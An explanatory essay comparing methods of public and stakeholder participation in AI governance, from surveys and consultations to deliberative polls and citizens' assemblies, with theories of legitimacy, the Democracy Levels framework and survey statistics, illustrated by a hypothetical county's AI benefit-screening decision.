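# Public and stakeholder participation in AI governance: how surveys, listening, dialogue and deliberation compare

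## The methods for asking the public about AI

Public participation in AI governance means that a government, company or community group asks people outside the organization how to build, use or regulate artificial intelligence. The views, experiences and judgments it gathers are called public input. This input comes from both the general public and stakeholders, who are the people or groups that a decision affects or that have an organized interest in it. The methods range from a five-minute questionnaire to an assembly that meets over several weekends. The choice of method does much to determine who answers and what kind of answers they give.

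Suppose a county's human services department wants to use AI software to screen benefit claims. The software would score each new claim, send the doubtful ones to a caseworker and pass the rest on for payment. Should the county allow this, and on what conditions? County agencies sometimes take hard questions to residents. In May 2025, for example, Eau Claire County's Department of Human Services and the local health department sponsored a citizens' assembly on homelessness (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

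### What the county could ask, and whom

The county could start with a survey, which puts the same fixed questions to many people and returns percentages. In its participation guidelines, the OECD distinguishes opinion polls, which use a random sample and can represent the whole population, from open surveys, which anyone can fill in and which usually cannot. In both, people answer based on what they already know. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, described surveys in poor American neighborhoods that kept finding strong demand for small playgrounds. Most of the women who answered did not know what else was on offer. Arnstein argued that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A resident would be in much the same position if they thought AI screening could only mean hunting for fraud and had never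 heard that it might also speed up simple approvals.

An open consultation is a public call for comment. The county would post its draft policy, set a deadline and receive written submissions from whoever chose to send them. The OECD warns that comment periods favor established organizations, since a good submission takes time and resources that most residents lack. Consultations can also draw few submissions. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted the submissions to three national calls for comment on AI: 510 in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia.

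Other methods use conversation, and their purpose matters more than their label. Listening is meant to hear people's experiences, dialogue to help participants understand one another, and deliberation to reach a judgment.

To listen, the county would interview claimants one at a time or bring several together in a listening session, and ask what happened when a payment came late or what it was like to appeal a refusal. Participants don't have to agree, and the county gets accounts in their own words. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) explains why this can be enough, using the philosopher John Dewey's image that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. Fung concludes that for some purposes people need only complain to policy makers.

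In a dialogue, a facilitator would bring together claimants, caseworkers and fraud investigators so that each could learn why the others see the software as they do. The county would get a better account of where they disagree and why, but participants would not have to make a recommendation.

Real events mix these purposes. Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, ran a one-hour session on AI with a Women's Institute, a local women's club, in an English village hall. The women picked pictures that matched their feelings about AI, heard a short history and some possible futures, and talked at their tables. At the end, Davies asked them to write cards with messages to government, industry or the community. Of 31 participants, 15 handed in a card, and time ran out before the group could discuss the messages or vote on them. So the session produced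 learning, some dialogue and a set of individual views, but no joint judgment. Organizers can also influence participants without meaning to. Some of the women felt that the framing pushed them toward engaging with AI and left too little room for refusing it.

Deliberation requires more of people, who weigh information and reasons with others before they settle on a view. They usually do this in a mini-public, a small group that organizers select to resemble the population. One form is the deliberative poll, which Fishkin and Luskin define as a survey of a random sample before and after its members deliberate by reading balanced briefing materials, talking in small groups with trained moderators and questioning competing experts and politicians. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the sample gathers for a weekend. The county would learn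 what share of residents backed AI screening before and after deliberating, and the participants would not have to agree.

Members of a citizens' assembly have to write recommendations together. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* describes 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery (sortition), who learn about an issue and deliberate before deciding what to recommend. An assembly in our county might recommend AI screening on condition that a caseworker signs every refusal. A citizens' jury or panel does the same work with fewer people in less time. These names are used loosely, though. The University of Wisconsin–Madison Division of Extension (2026) describes the Eau Claire assembly as lasting a single day. Its organizers matched participants to county residents on age, locality, housing status and length of residency, and 15 percent of participants had experienced homelessness.

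In opinion mapping, residents, without meeting, use software such as Polis to write short statements ("a person should sign every refusal") and vote on one another's. The software groups residents who vote alike, and the county sees which statements divide the groups and which most groups accept.

In community-led governance, the people a system affects make the rules or share in making them. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a catalog of 131 participatory AI projects, lists data stewardship as one family of participation, with evidence such as community licensing terms and data access committees. In some Indigenous language projects, the community has authority over how others may use its data. The equivalent in our county would be a claimants' organization that could decide which records the software may read.

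### How the formats compare

The figures below for community conversations, community assemblies and citizens' assemblies come from Davies, and those for focus groups (small groups that test a proposal) come from the OECD. Surveys, interviews and opinion mapping have no standard length, so those entries are rough.

| Method | Participants | Time per person | Selection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
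| Survey | Hundreds to thousands | Minutes | Random sample, or anyone who answers | Percentages |
| Open consultation | 73 to 510 submissions in three national calls on AI | As long as a submission takes | Self-selection | Written comments |
| Interview | One at a time | About an hour | Organizer's choice | Personal accounts |
| Focus group | 8–10 | A day or less | Organizer's choice | Detailed feedback on a proposal |
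| Community conversation (listening or dialogue) | Whoever attends | 1.5–3 hours | Open invitation | Questions and views |
| Community assembly | 15–50 | 4–16 hours | Invitations that aim for diversity | Individual and shared views, proposed actions |
| Deliberative poll | Varies | A weekend | Random sample | Opinions before and after |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34–46 on average | 4–5 days | Lottery | Joint recommendations |
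| Citizens' assembly | 30–100 | 30–40 hours | Lottery | Report with recommendations |
| Opinion mapping | No upper limit | Minutes | Usually an open link | Votes and opinion groups |
| Community-led governance | Varies | Continuing | Members of the community or their representatives | Rules and decisions |

Estimates of how long a citizens' assembly lasts differ. Davies's figure of 30 to 40 hours amounts to four to six days. The Institute for Government, using 2023 OECD data on 89 assemblies, reports an average of 85 people meeting for nine days over 17 weeks. An earlier OECD tally by Česnulaitytė gives averages of 90 people and 18.8 days over 47 weeks, but it covers only six assemblies, all in Canada or Ireland, on matters such as electoral reform and constitutional questions. I don't expect a county to need nearly 18 days to consider one piece of software.

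Cost may determine whether organizers choose a citizens' assembly or a citizens' jury. The Institute for Government found that, among organizers who reported their costs, the average was about £758,000 for an assembly and £84,000 for a jury.

### Three ways to classify participation

A list of formats leaves out how much power participants have, and this was Arnstein's subject. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal program for poor urban neighborhoods, and had watched officials collect signatures and hold meetings without giving anything up. The result was a ladder of eight rungs, which rise with the citizens' power over the outcome:

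1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

Arnstein called the lowest two rungs of her ladder non-participation, because officials set out to "educate" or "cure" people. Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism, and real citizen power begins at partnership. Attitude surveys and public hearings count as consultation. A citizens' assembly that can only advise would count as placation, where people may make recommendations but officials keep the right to decide. Community-led governance can reach delegated power. In Arnstein's example, a New Haven neighborhood corporation held 11 of the 21 seats on the local Model Cities board and had the authority to prepare the whole plan.

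Arnstein's ladder is still the usual starting point for complaints about participation-washing, the practice of presenting a process as participatory when participants had no real influence. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, because neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs.

Fung's objection goes deeper. The ladder, Fung argued, fuses a measure of influence with a verdict on it, as though more citizen power were always better, when in some settings a consultative role suits the public more than full control. Fung replaced the single scale with three:

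- Who takes part. The scale runs from expert administrators, through paid and unpaid stakeholders, random samples and targeted recruitment, to meetings open to all and finally the public at large.
- How they communicate and decide. People may listen as spectators, express preferences or develop them. Where the group has to make a choice, it may bargain and add up votes, or deliberate. The last mode is technical expertise, which usually leaves citizens out.
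- What authority they have. At the low end participants only educate themselves. Above that they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them or decide directly.

A public hearing is open to all, but most people there listen while a few speak, and the officials commit only to hearing advice. A deliberative poll draws a random sample of people, who develop their preferences before stating them, and it needs no formal power either. The two would be close together on the ladder because both leave the decision with officials. Fung's scheme shows how much they differ in who speaks and in how much people think before speaking, so I find it more useful for choosing between methods, though the ladder is better for asking whether the choice made any difference.

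Practitioners mostly use a third tool, the spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation. It has five levels, and at each level the organizer makes the public a promise. In the version from IAP2, as the association is known, the promises amount to this:

| Level | Promise to the public |
|---|---|
| Inform | We will keep you informed |
| Consult | We will listen, and tell you how your input influenced the decision |
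| Involve | The options will directly reflect your concerns |
| Collaborate | We will build your advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | We will implement what you decide |

IAP2's spectrum lists surveys and public comment under "consult", deliberative polling under "involve" and citizens' juries under "empower". The placement of juries is doubtful because "empower" implies a promise to implement what participants decide, and most juries and assemblies only make recommendations to whoever does decide. In Ireland, the Institute for Government explains, the government has no duty to accept an assembly's recommendations, though it must say why it rejects any of them. A county placing its own process on the spectrum would do better to start from the promise it is prepared to keep than from the name of the format.

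The spectrum may soon change. IAP2 (2026) took comments on a revision until June 17, 2026, and the final proposals went to its international body in late July. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, explains that the revision would remove "inform" as a level because one-way communication gives people no influence. The other levels would become "providing input", "exploring together", "designing together" and "delegating authority". IAP2 had not yet adopted the changes at that point.

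### Three tests, and the evidence for them

The best method for the county depends on what it wants from the exercise, and three tests cover most of what people ask of public input.

The first is legitimacy. Fung calls a policy legitimate when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it, though theorists disagree about what those reasons are. The hard case is whether a claimant who opposed AI screening and lost could still regard the decision as fair.

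Inclusion concerns whether the people a decision affects are present, can speak and can influence the result. Presence alone is not enough. For example, Davies built the opening activity in the village hall around picture cards, then found that several of the women had impaired sight.

The last test is how conflicts between values are handled. People can reasonably want faster payment, privacy and protection from false suspicion from a benefits office, but the county may not be able to provide all three in full. It needs a procedure for turning many views into one result, such as majority vote, consensus or a veto for those most at risk. Even if 60 percent of residents support AI screening, the county still has to work out what it owes the other 40 percent.

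Judging how well a method does on these tests depends partly on evidence, and a study's design limits what anyone can conclude from it. A survey records people's opinions on the day but doesn't show what they would think with more information. A case report can document what an assembly recommended and what officials then did, but not what officials would have done without the assembly. Researchers can measure changes of opinion by questioning participants before and after a discussion, though news events or the repeated questions might have caused those changes. A control group helps to rule out these other causes, particularly when researchers choose at random who joins the discussion.

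Even then, the number of groups matters. The University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) describes a field experiment in an English town in April 2026. A community centre agreed to recruit 30 residents. One three-hour mini-public worked without an AI assistant, and another worked with one a week later. Any difference between them might come from the assistant, but it might equally come from one forceful speaker or from the facilitators having already run the session once. People in the same group also influence one another, so 30 participants in two groups are closer to two observations than to 30. To isolate the assistant's effect, researchers would need many such groups, randomly assigned to work with or without it.

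## What theory says makes public input legitimate

A decision has normative legitimacy if it has a right to be accepted, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber thought that every system of authority depends on people believing it is legitimate, and that this belief comes from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but it can't show whether a decision is normatively legitimate.

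Suppose the county secretly lets the vendor of its screening software choose the members of a residents' panel, and nobody finds out. Most residents might mistakenly call the process fair. A fair process could just as easily lose public trust because of a false rumor. The political theorist David Beetham linked the two senses of legitimacy by arguing that power is legitimate when people can justify it "in terms of their beliefs", whether or not they approve of it. The vendor's panel fails this test because residents who believe in impartial selection would reject it if they knew who chose its members.

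A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. The philosopher John Rawls argued that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice. So a claimant could think the screening policy is a mistake and still accept that the county had the right to adopt it.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that people who believe their government is legitimate comply with policies they dislike, even when they could easily get away with not complying. Without that belief, a government would be ineffective or would have to run a police state. Policies therefore need more justification the more they interfere with people's lives. Software that can hold up a family's rent money needs far more justification than software that sorts a county's incoming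 mail.

Scharpf divides the justification into input legitimacy, which comes from government by the people, and output legitimacy, which comes from government for the people. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between the two, inside the process of governing. The county's decision on AI screening could succeed or fail on each:

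| Type | What it depends on | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | People's preferences shape the decision | Claimants' complaints reach the elected county board before it votes | The board signs the contract before asking anyone |
| Throughput | The process is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation | The department publishes error rates, and a named official answers for them | The vendor writes the only evaluation |
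| Output | The policy works and fits people's values | Valid claims are paid sooner, with few false suspicions | The software flags thousands of valid claims |

Input and output can partly make up for each other. Residents may forgive a mediocre policy they helped to choose, or accept an effective one they had no part in choosing. Schmidt argues that good throughput, meaning a well-run process, won't persuade the public to accept a bad policy or a lack of participation, but a corrupt or incompetent process damages trust however good the policy is. If the vendor writes the only evaluation, for example, residents have no reason to believe the error rates, even if the software is accurate. Schmidt (2019) later wrote in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that throughput is indispensable but cannot replace the other two.

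Schmidt developed the idea for the European Union and defined a standard without testing it, so the claim about how the public reacts remains a hypothesis for AI policy. If it holds, good facilitation and attractive briefing papers can't make up for a failure to use the results.

Output legitimacy also depends on whether a government can solve the problem. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf argued that European integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy. A county that buys software it cannot inspect or correct takes a similar risk.

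### The argument for deliberation

Surveys and elections also provide input, so defenders of deliberation have to show that weighing reasons together adds something beyond counting preferences. Jürgen Habermas, James Fishkin and Hélène Landemore each argue that it does, from different premises.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas began with the fact that laws bind people who would rather not obey them. Citizens of modern societies don't share a religion or tradition that could justify a law to all of them, so it has to be justified by reasons they could accept. Immanuel Kant thought each person could test a rule alone, by asking whether everyone could follow it. Habermas wanted people to test it together in discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the rules for that discussion: anyone able to speak and act may take part, introduce or question any claim,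 and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to prevent this.

Habermas concluded that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in such a discussion. He called this the discourse principle. Applied to laws, it means that a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a lawmaking process that is itself legally constituted. Participants may appeal to moral principles, shared values or practical concerns, and may settle on a fair compromise.

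The word "could" matters because no real discussion includes everyone a rule affects, so Habermas had to allow participants to argue on behalf of people who are absent. The principle is also more useful for ruling options out than for choosing between them. A policy of refusing claims without giving a reason would fail, since no claimant could be expected to accept it, but a policy that favors speed and one that favors privacy might both pass.

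Habermas (2006) acknowledged in *Political Communication in Media Society* that it is an empirical question whether discussion improves decisions. In one study he cited, the political scientist Michael Neblo asked people for their opinions on issues such as affirmative action, had them debate and decide in groups five weeks later, and asked them individually again five weeks after that. Opinions moved in one direction instead of polarizing, and participants' trust in the fairness of the procedure grew. Habermas cautioned that small-group studies lend only limited support to a theory about whole societies.

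Fishkin's argument is more practical, and it goes in four steps:

1. Democratic government should respond to the will of the people.
2. Ordinary polls and referendums are a poor guide to that will, because most people know little about most policies and talk mainly with people who agree with them.
3. Organizers can give a random sample the time, information and opposing arguments that the public lacks.
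4. Since the sample resembles the public, its conclusions show what the public would think under the same conditions.

*Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019) calls the last step the "hypothetical inference" and describes it as both the method's merit and its vulnerability. The inference requires a representative sample and good conditions. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes those conditions. Participants should support their arguments with accurate facts, hear opposing arguments, listen with respect and judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them. The discussion should also cover every view that a significant part of the population holds.

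The sample doesn't have to grow with the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95 percent margin of error on a percentage is at most about 98/√*n* points. With 400 people, that is roughly 5 points, whether the population is 100,000 or 300 million. With 100 people, a common size for a citizens' assembly, it is roughly 10 points, so an assembly vote of 55 to 45 is weak evidence of which side the whole public would take. The formula also assumes that everyone invited turns up. In the deliberative polls that Fishkin and Luskin reviewed, those who came were slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who didn't.

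In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore argues for including many people in political decisions because this should make the decisions better. The argument assumes that some answers to political questions are better than others. People who think alike tend to get stuck at the same point in a problem, whereas someone with a different background may see a way forward. Nobody knows in advance whose perspective a future problem will need, so the safest course is to include many people, chosen by lottery if the society is too large for everyone to take part. Landemore drew on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones.

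One condition is that the group can recognize a better answer when someone proposes it. That is plausible when the county asks why its software keeps flagging seasonal workers, because a former farmhand may know that their income arrives in bursts, and the programmers can check. It is much less plausible when the county asks how many false suspicions are acceptable in exchange for paying people a week sooner, because people who value these things differently will disagree about which answer is better. Diversity still helps reveal what is at stake, but it doesn't settle the question.

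Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that many decisions about AI, from which data to collect to what goal a system should have, are largely about values. They agree with critics of public input that ordinary people shouldn't decide technical matters.

### What the critics say

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion rewards people who already have status. In studies of American juries, men and people with higher-status jobs talked more and were more likely to lead. If participants also expect arguments to be calm and general, an angry claimant with a story about one missed payment will seem less reasonable than an official with a chart. Sanders proposed testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to seek common ground. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the philosopher Iris Marion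 Young wanted to keep deliberation but widen it to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

The best reply is that Habermas's rules already allow people to express needs and desires, so the theory doesn't exclude stories, and that the moderators of deliberative polls draw out quiet participants and restrain talkative ones. Fishkin and Luskin also found that participants' social characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how their opinions changed. If the privileged had been persuading everyone else, poorer and less educated participants should have moved more, or in a different direction.

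This is good evidence against unequal persuasion in well-moderated discussions. It is weaker evidence against a bias that affects everyone equally, such as one created by a briefing paper that treats fraud as the main problem with benefits. It also doesn't cover meetings without trained moderators, and many local consultations are run without them. The county could reduce both risks by having claimants help write the briefing and testify before the discussion starts.

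The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the aim of rational agreement. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argued that every consensus reflects someone's power and leaves something out. In her view, democracy should let opponents fight openly as adversaries who accept each other's right to exist, rather than persuade them that they agree. Suppose an assembly unanimously recommends "meaningful human review" of the county's software. The phrase may hide a conflict between residents who want a better fraud detector and residents who think the county shouldn't treat poor people as suspects at all. Choosing assembly members by lottery can make this worse, because it selects individuals and passes over the unions and claimants' organizations that would continue to press the conflict.

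Deliberation doesn't have to end in agreement, though, since a deliberative poll can report a split. Fishkin and Luskin found that discussion can instead help people agree on what they disagree about, at least on less familiar issues. This matters for voting. Imagine three equal groups of residents with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | AI with a caseworker's signature | AI alone |
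| B | AI with a caseworker's signature | AI alone | No AI |
| C | AI alone | No AI | AI with a caseworker's signature |

Two of the three groups prefer no AI to AI with a signature, two prefer AI with a signature to AI alone, and two prefer AI alone to no AI. Every option loses to another, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Suppose discussion leads everyone to see the options as a line from less automation to more, and to prefer options closer to their favorite. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. Group C would then rank AI with a signature second, and that option would beat both alternatives in a majority vote, even though the groups still want different things.

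That answers Mouffe's objection to consensus, but not the worry about who sets the options. A county that offered only these three would have left out, for example, simplifying the benefit rules so that there was less to screen.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to Fishkin's fourth step. Participants in a mini-public learn things and change their minds, so by the end they no longer think like the public they came from. Expecting everyone else to accept their conclusions is asking for blind deference, because the others haven't heard the arguments and can't tell whether they would have been convinced. The more deliberation changes opinions, the worse this problem becomes. In a 1999 deliberative poll in Australia, support for the referendum proposal to make the country a republic rose by 16 percent, according to Fishkin and Luskin. Voters then rejected the proposal,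 so a government that had followed the sample would have overruled the people it was supposed to represent.

People already defer to legislators and judges whose debates they haven't followed, but this only partly justifies deferring to a mini-public, because voters can remove legislators and judges have to give reasons. The deference is less blind, and easier to justify, if the mini-public publishes its evidence, reasons and dissents and leaves the decision to bodies that the wider public can influence. Lafont accepts this use and sees mini-publics as a way to start a public debate or challenge a decision. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have also proposed a Deliberation Day, which would involve the whole population so that nobody had to defer to a sample.

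Fishkin describes another solution, from Athens in the fourth century BC, where a proposal passed by the Assembly became law only if a body of citizens chosen by lot approved it after a day of argument. The Athenians used lotteries so often that about one citizen in three served on the Council of 500 at some point. A randomly chosen group is easier to trust if you have served in one, but few people could serve in an occasional national assembly of 100.

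Some politicians object more simply that elected bodies already have the public's mandate. Scharpf's account of constitutional democracy supports this view. Elected officials generally hold the power to adopt new policies, and even an independent central bank works under laws that a majority could change. Voters can also remove a county board at the next election, which they can't do with a panel that has already dissolved.

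Fishkin concedes that citizen deliberation would be much less necessary if legislatures deliberated as James Madison hoped the US Senate would. In practice, party discipline usually decides how members vote. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive, responsive or effective government. These are reasons for elected bodies to seek help, but they don't give a panel the right to overrule anyone. The objection therefore succeeds against a panel that claims its own authority, but not against one that advises an elected body or exercises powers that body has lawfully delegated. In Paris, for instance, members of the permanent citizens' assembly draft policy with legislators.

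The objection is weaker still when the decision belongs to an AI company, since nobody elected its executives. Ovadya and colleagues argue that government regulation of such companies is crucial but insufficient, because companies know more about their systems, can act faster than regulators and operate across borders. Public input could improve a company's decisions in the meantime, though the company would still have to obey the law.

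### What listening and dialogue can claim

A listening session can't authorize a decision under any of these theories. The participants haven't compared the options or answered opposing arguments, and nobody chose them to represent the public. If 40 claimants describe their experiences with late payments, the county learns about that problem, but it still can't say that claimants support AI screening.

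Listening sessions can still add legitimacy in two ways, the first of which is by gathering information. Habermas gave deliberation three functions in a democracy: to bring together issues and information, to work through the arguments for and against, and to produce the reasoned yes or no that decides the matter. The informal public sphere, where people talk without power to decide, mainly performs the first function, as does a listening session. If claimants explain that several relatives share one phone, the county can remove shared numbers from its list of fraud signals, which improves output legitimacy.

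The other is recognition, meaning that an institution treats people as having experiences and standing that count. Young's emphasis on greeting and storytelling comes close to this. In dialogue, participants also recognize one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes this kind of communication as seeking mutual understanding rather than getting one's way. Recognition has value even if no policy changes, provided the county was honest about what the meeting was for.

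Habermas also separates political influence from political power. Public opinion has influence, but only public offices have the power to authorize binding decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) draw a similar line for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They argue that these models could strengthen the informal public sphere but should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, where people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures. On that view, a county could use a model to help residents find information about the screening policy, but not to replace the board's vote on it.

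### Losers' consent

Whether the losers accept a decision as fair is a better test of legitimacy than whether the winners do, because winners tend to think well of the process that gave them what they wanted. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, a term from the study of elections, where defeated parties have to hand over power or stay out of it. The idea fits Scharpf's account closely, since legitimacy matters most when people have to comply with a decision they opposed.

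Suppose 60 percent of a county's residents support AI screening, 40 percent oppose it, and the county adopts it. Under one process, 95 percent of the winners and 30 percent of the losers call the decision fair. Under another, 75 percent of the winners and 60 percent of the losers do. The overall rating is 69 percent in both cases, but most of the losers reject the decision under the first process and accept it under the second. The average alone would not show this difference. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different processes and compare the losers, as one experiment with AI in the deliberation has done.

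Even so, the losers' answers measure only perceived legitimacy. People may accept a decision because they are resigned to it, because it hardly affects them or because they don't know how the county made it. They may also have good reason to refuse. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that oppressed minorities often regard institutions as illegitimate because they correctly see the social order as unjust. People accept losing more easily when they can hope to win next time, so a group that loses every time has less reason to consent. The county should therefore ask who the losers are, why they object and whether they can reopen the decision.

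Majority rule also presupposes a group whose members accept being outvoted by one another. Scharpf calls such a group a demos and notes that not every collection of people is one. The residents of a county probably are, but a chatbot's users across 100 countries may not be, which is a problem for proposals to convene a global assembly on AI.

### The Democracy Levels framework

Arguments about legitimacy often turn on how much power participants really had. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for this, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each level marks a further transfer of power from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or government department, to a democratic process. In the county, the levels would look like this:

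| Level | Role of the democratic process | County example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The department writes the screening rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Residents make recommendations, and the department interprets them |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | Residents write rules that take effect unless the department amends or vetoes them under criteria set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The residents' rules take effect without a veto, if they are lawful and feasible |
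| L4 | Starts automatically | Every new version of the software triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Residents' bodies also decide when and how such processes run, subject to checks and balances |

Unlike Arnstein's ladder, the framework doesn't assume that higher is better. Ovadya and colleagues assess separately whether the process is good enough for the power it holds. They consider its quality (for instance, whether participants are representative and informed), whether the authority can and does commit itself to the result, and whether the public knows about and accepts the process. Giving binding power to an uninformed or easily manipulated panel could lock in a bad decision. They see the strongest moral case for transferring power where a decision burdens other people, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Benefit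 screening meets the first two conditions because it burdens claimants who need the money and can't get it elsewhere.

The framework's example from a company is Collective Constitutional AI, a project by the AI developer Anthropic. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic then merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles in a released model. Ovadya and colleagues rate the project as arguably L1, because the public informed the decision but Anthropic chose how to use the input. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles beforehand, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

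Bodies with more power aren't always more representative. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions on individual posts, reaches L4 because it regularly makes binding decisions, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company, so they are at L1.

Ovadya and colleagues imagine a UK government citizens' assembly on the risks of AI persuasion. A lottery selects 100 people who roughly match the population on age, gender, geography, education and home ownership. They spend 60 hours over six full days and four evenings hearing evidence and agreeing on recommendations, and the government promises to respond publicly. The process is far more demanding than a survey, but it is also L1 under the framework's definitions, because the government remains free to reject the recommendations. L1 is therefore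 a very broad category, and distinguishing between such exercises depends mostly on the separate assessment of quality.

To reach L2, the assembly would have to write rules that could take effect without changes, and ministers would have to publish their grounds for a veto before seeing the rules. L3 would be harder to reach. Ministers could promise to adopt whatever the assembly decided, but under the UK constitution Parliament can repeal any law, so a later majority could undo the result.

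## Surveys of public opinion on AI

Surveys supply more of the evidence on public attitudes to AI than any other method. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) drew on 30 studies, mainly from the UK, of which 14 were representative surveys. It found that people welcome AI for tasks such as detecting cancer but worry about it making life-changing decisions, such as who qualifies for welfare benefits.

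### From a sample to a population

AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' professional association, distinguishes two ways of finding respondents. For a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a list that covers almost everyone, such as a list of all residential addresses. For a nonprobability sample, they use volunteers, often members of an online panel who answer surveys for small payments. Random selection is expensive, so most of the AI surveys described here use online panels.

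Panel companies use quotas and weights to try to make their volunteers resemble the population. A quota sets how many people to recruit from each group, so that groups such as retired men aren't overrepresented. After the survey, weights adjust how much each person's answer counts. Suppose half of a county's adults are under 45, but only 200 of the 1,000 people who answer a survey there are. The researchers would count each younger person's answer 2.5 times and each older person's 0.625 times, so that each age group contributes half of the result.

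For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share of people who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. If researchers drew many random samples from the same population, about 95 percent of them would give a result within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when *p* is 50 percent, so pollsters usually quote it for that case:

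| Sample | Calculation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 1.96 × √(0.25/52,000) | ±0.43 points |
| 1,000 | 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) | ±3.1 points |
| 40 | 1.96 × √(0.25/40) | ±15.5 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so surveying 52 times as many people makes the result only about seven times as precise. The county's main problem is measuring opinion within small groups. A survey of 1,000 residents might include 40 benefit claimants, and if 60 percent of those opposed AI screening, the share among all claimants could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent.

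Weighting widens the margin of error because it makes the result depend heavily on a few people. In the county's survey, 200 younger residents supply half of the result, so a few unusual answers among them shift it more than they would in a balanced sample. AAPOR (2016) gives a common correction: multiply the margin by √(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the multiplier is 1.25, so the margin for the county's 1,000 answers grows from ±3.1 to ±3.9 points, about what an unweighted sample of 640 would give.

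The formula also assumes that chance in who gets sampled is the only source of error, which isn't true of online panels. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, points out that people without internet access can't join a panel, and that they are probably a small share of the people who would never join one. Suppose a fifth of the population would never join, and 51 percent of them favor a policy, compared with 71 percent of everyone else. A panel survey would then overstate support by 4 percentage points, whether it had 1,000 respondents or 52,000.

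Researchers can check this kind of bias against facts known from other sources. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared American samples on 40 such facts and ranks volunteer internet panels as the least accurate type. Opinions about AI have no official figure to check against, but researchers can put the same questions to two panels. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* did this in late 2024 with 1,099 American adults from Ipsos and similar panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics. Even after weighting to the census, the two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66 percent in the Ipsos sample and 57 percent in the Prolific sample.

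Prolific users had more experience of AI than the Ipsos sample (64 percent had held a conversation with an AI system, against 29 percent), but neither this nor age, income or politics reliably explained the differences in results. Weighting on those traits therefore wouldn't remove the differences. Since the Ipsos sample also came from panels, the test can't establish which figure is right, but it shows that the choice of panel can change results by more than the published margin of error.

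Some survey responses may come from AI bots. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a critical talk to fellow pollsters, cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of bots in 6 to 19.6 percent of responses across several panels, and in 41 percent on one. AAPOR lets pollsters publish a margin of error for a volunteer panel only if they explain the assumptions behind it.

### The Anthropic Public Record

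In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first results of a survey series, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic 2026). The polling company YouGov conducted the survey for Anthropic in November and December 2025, questioning 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Seventy-one percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent who trusted the federal government and 43 percent who trusted independent experts.

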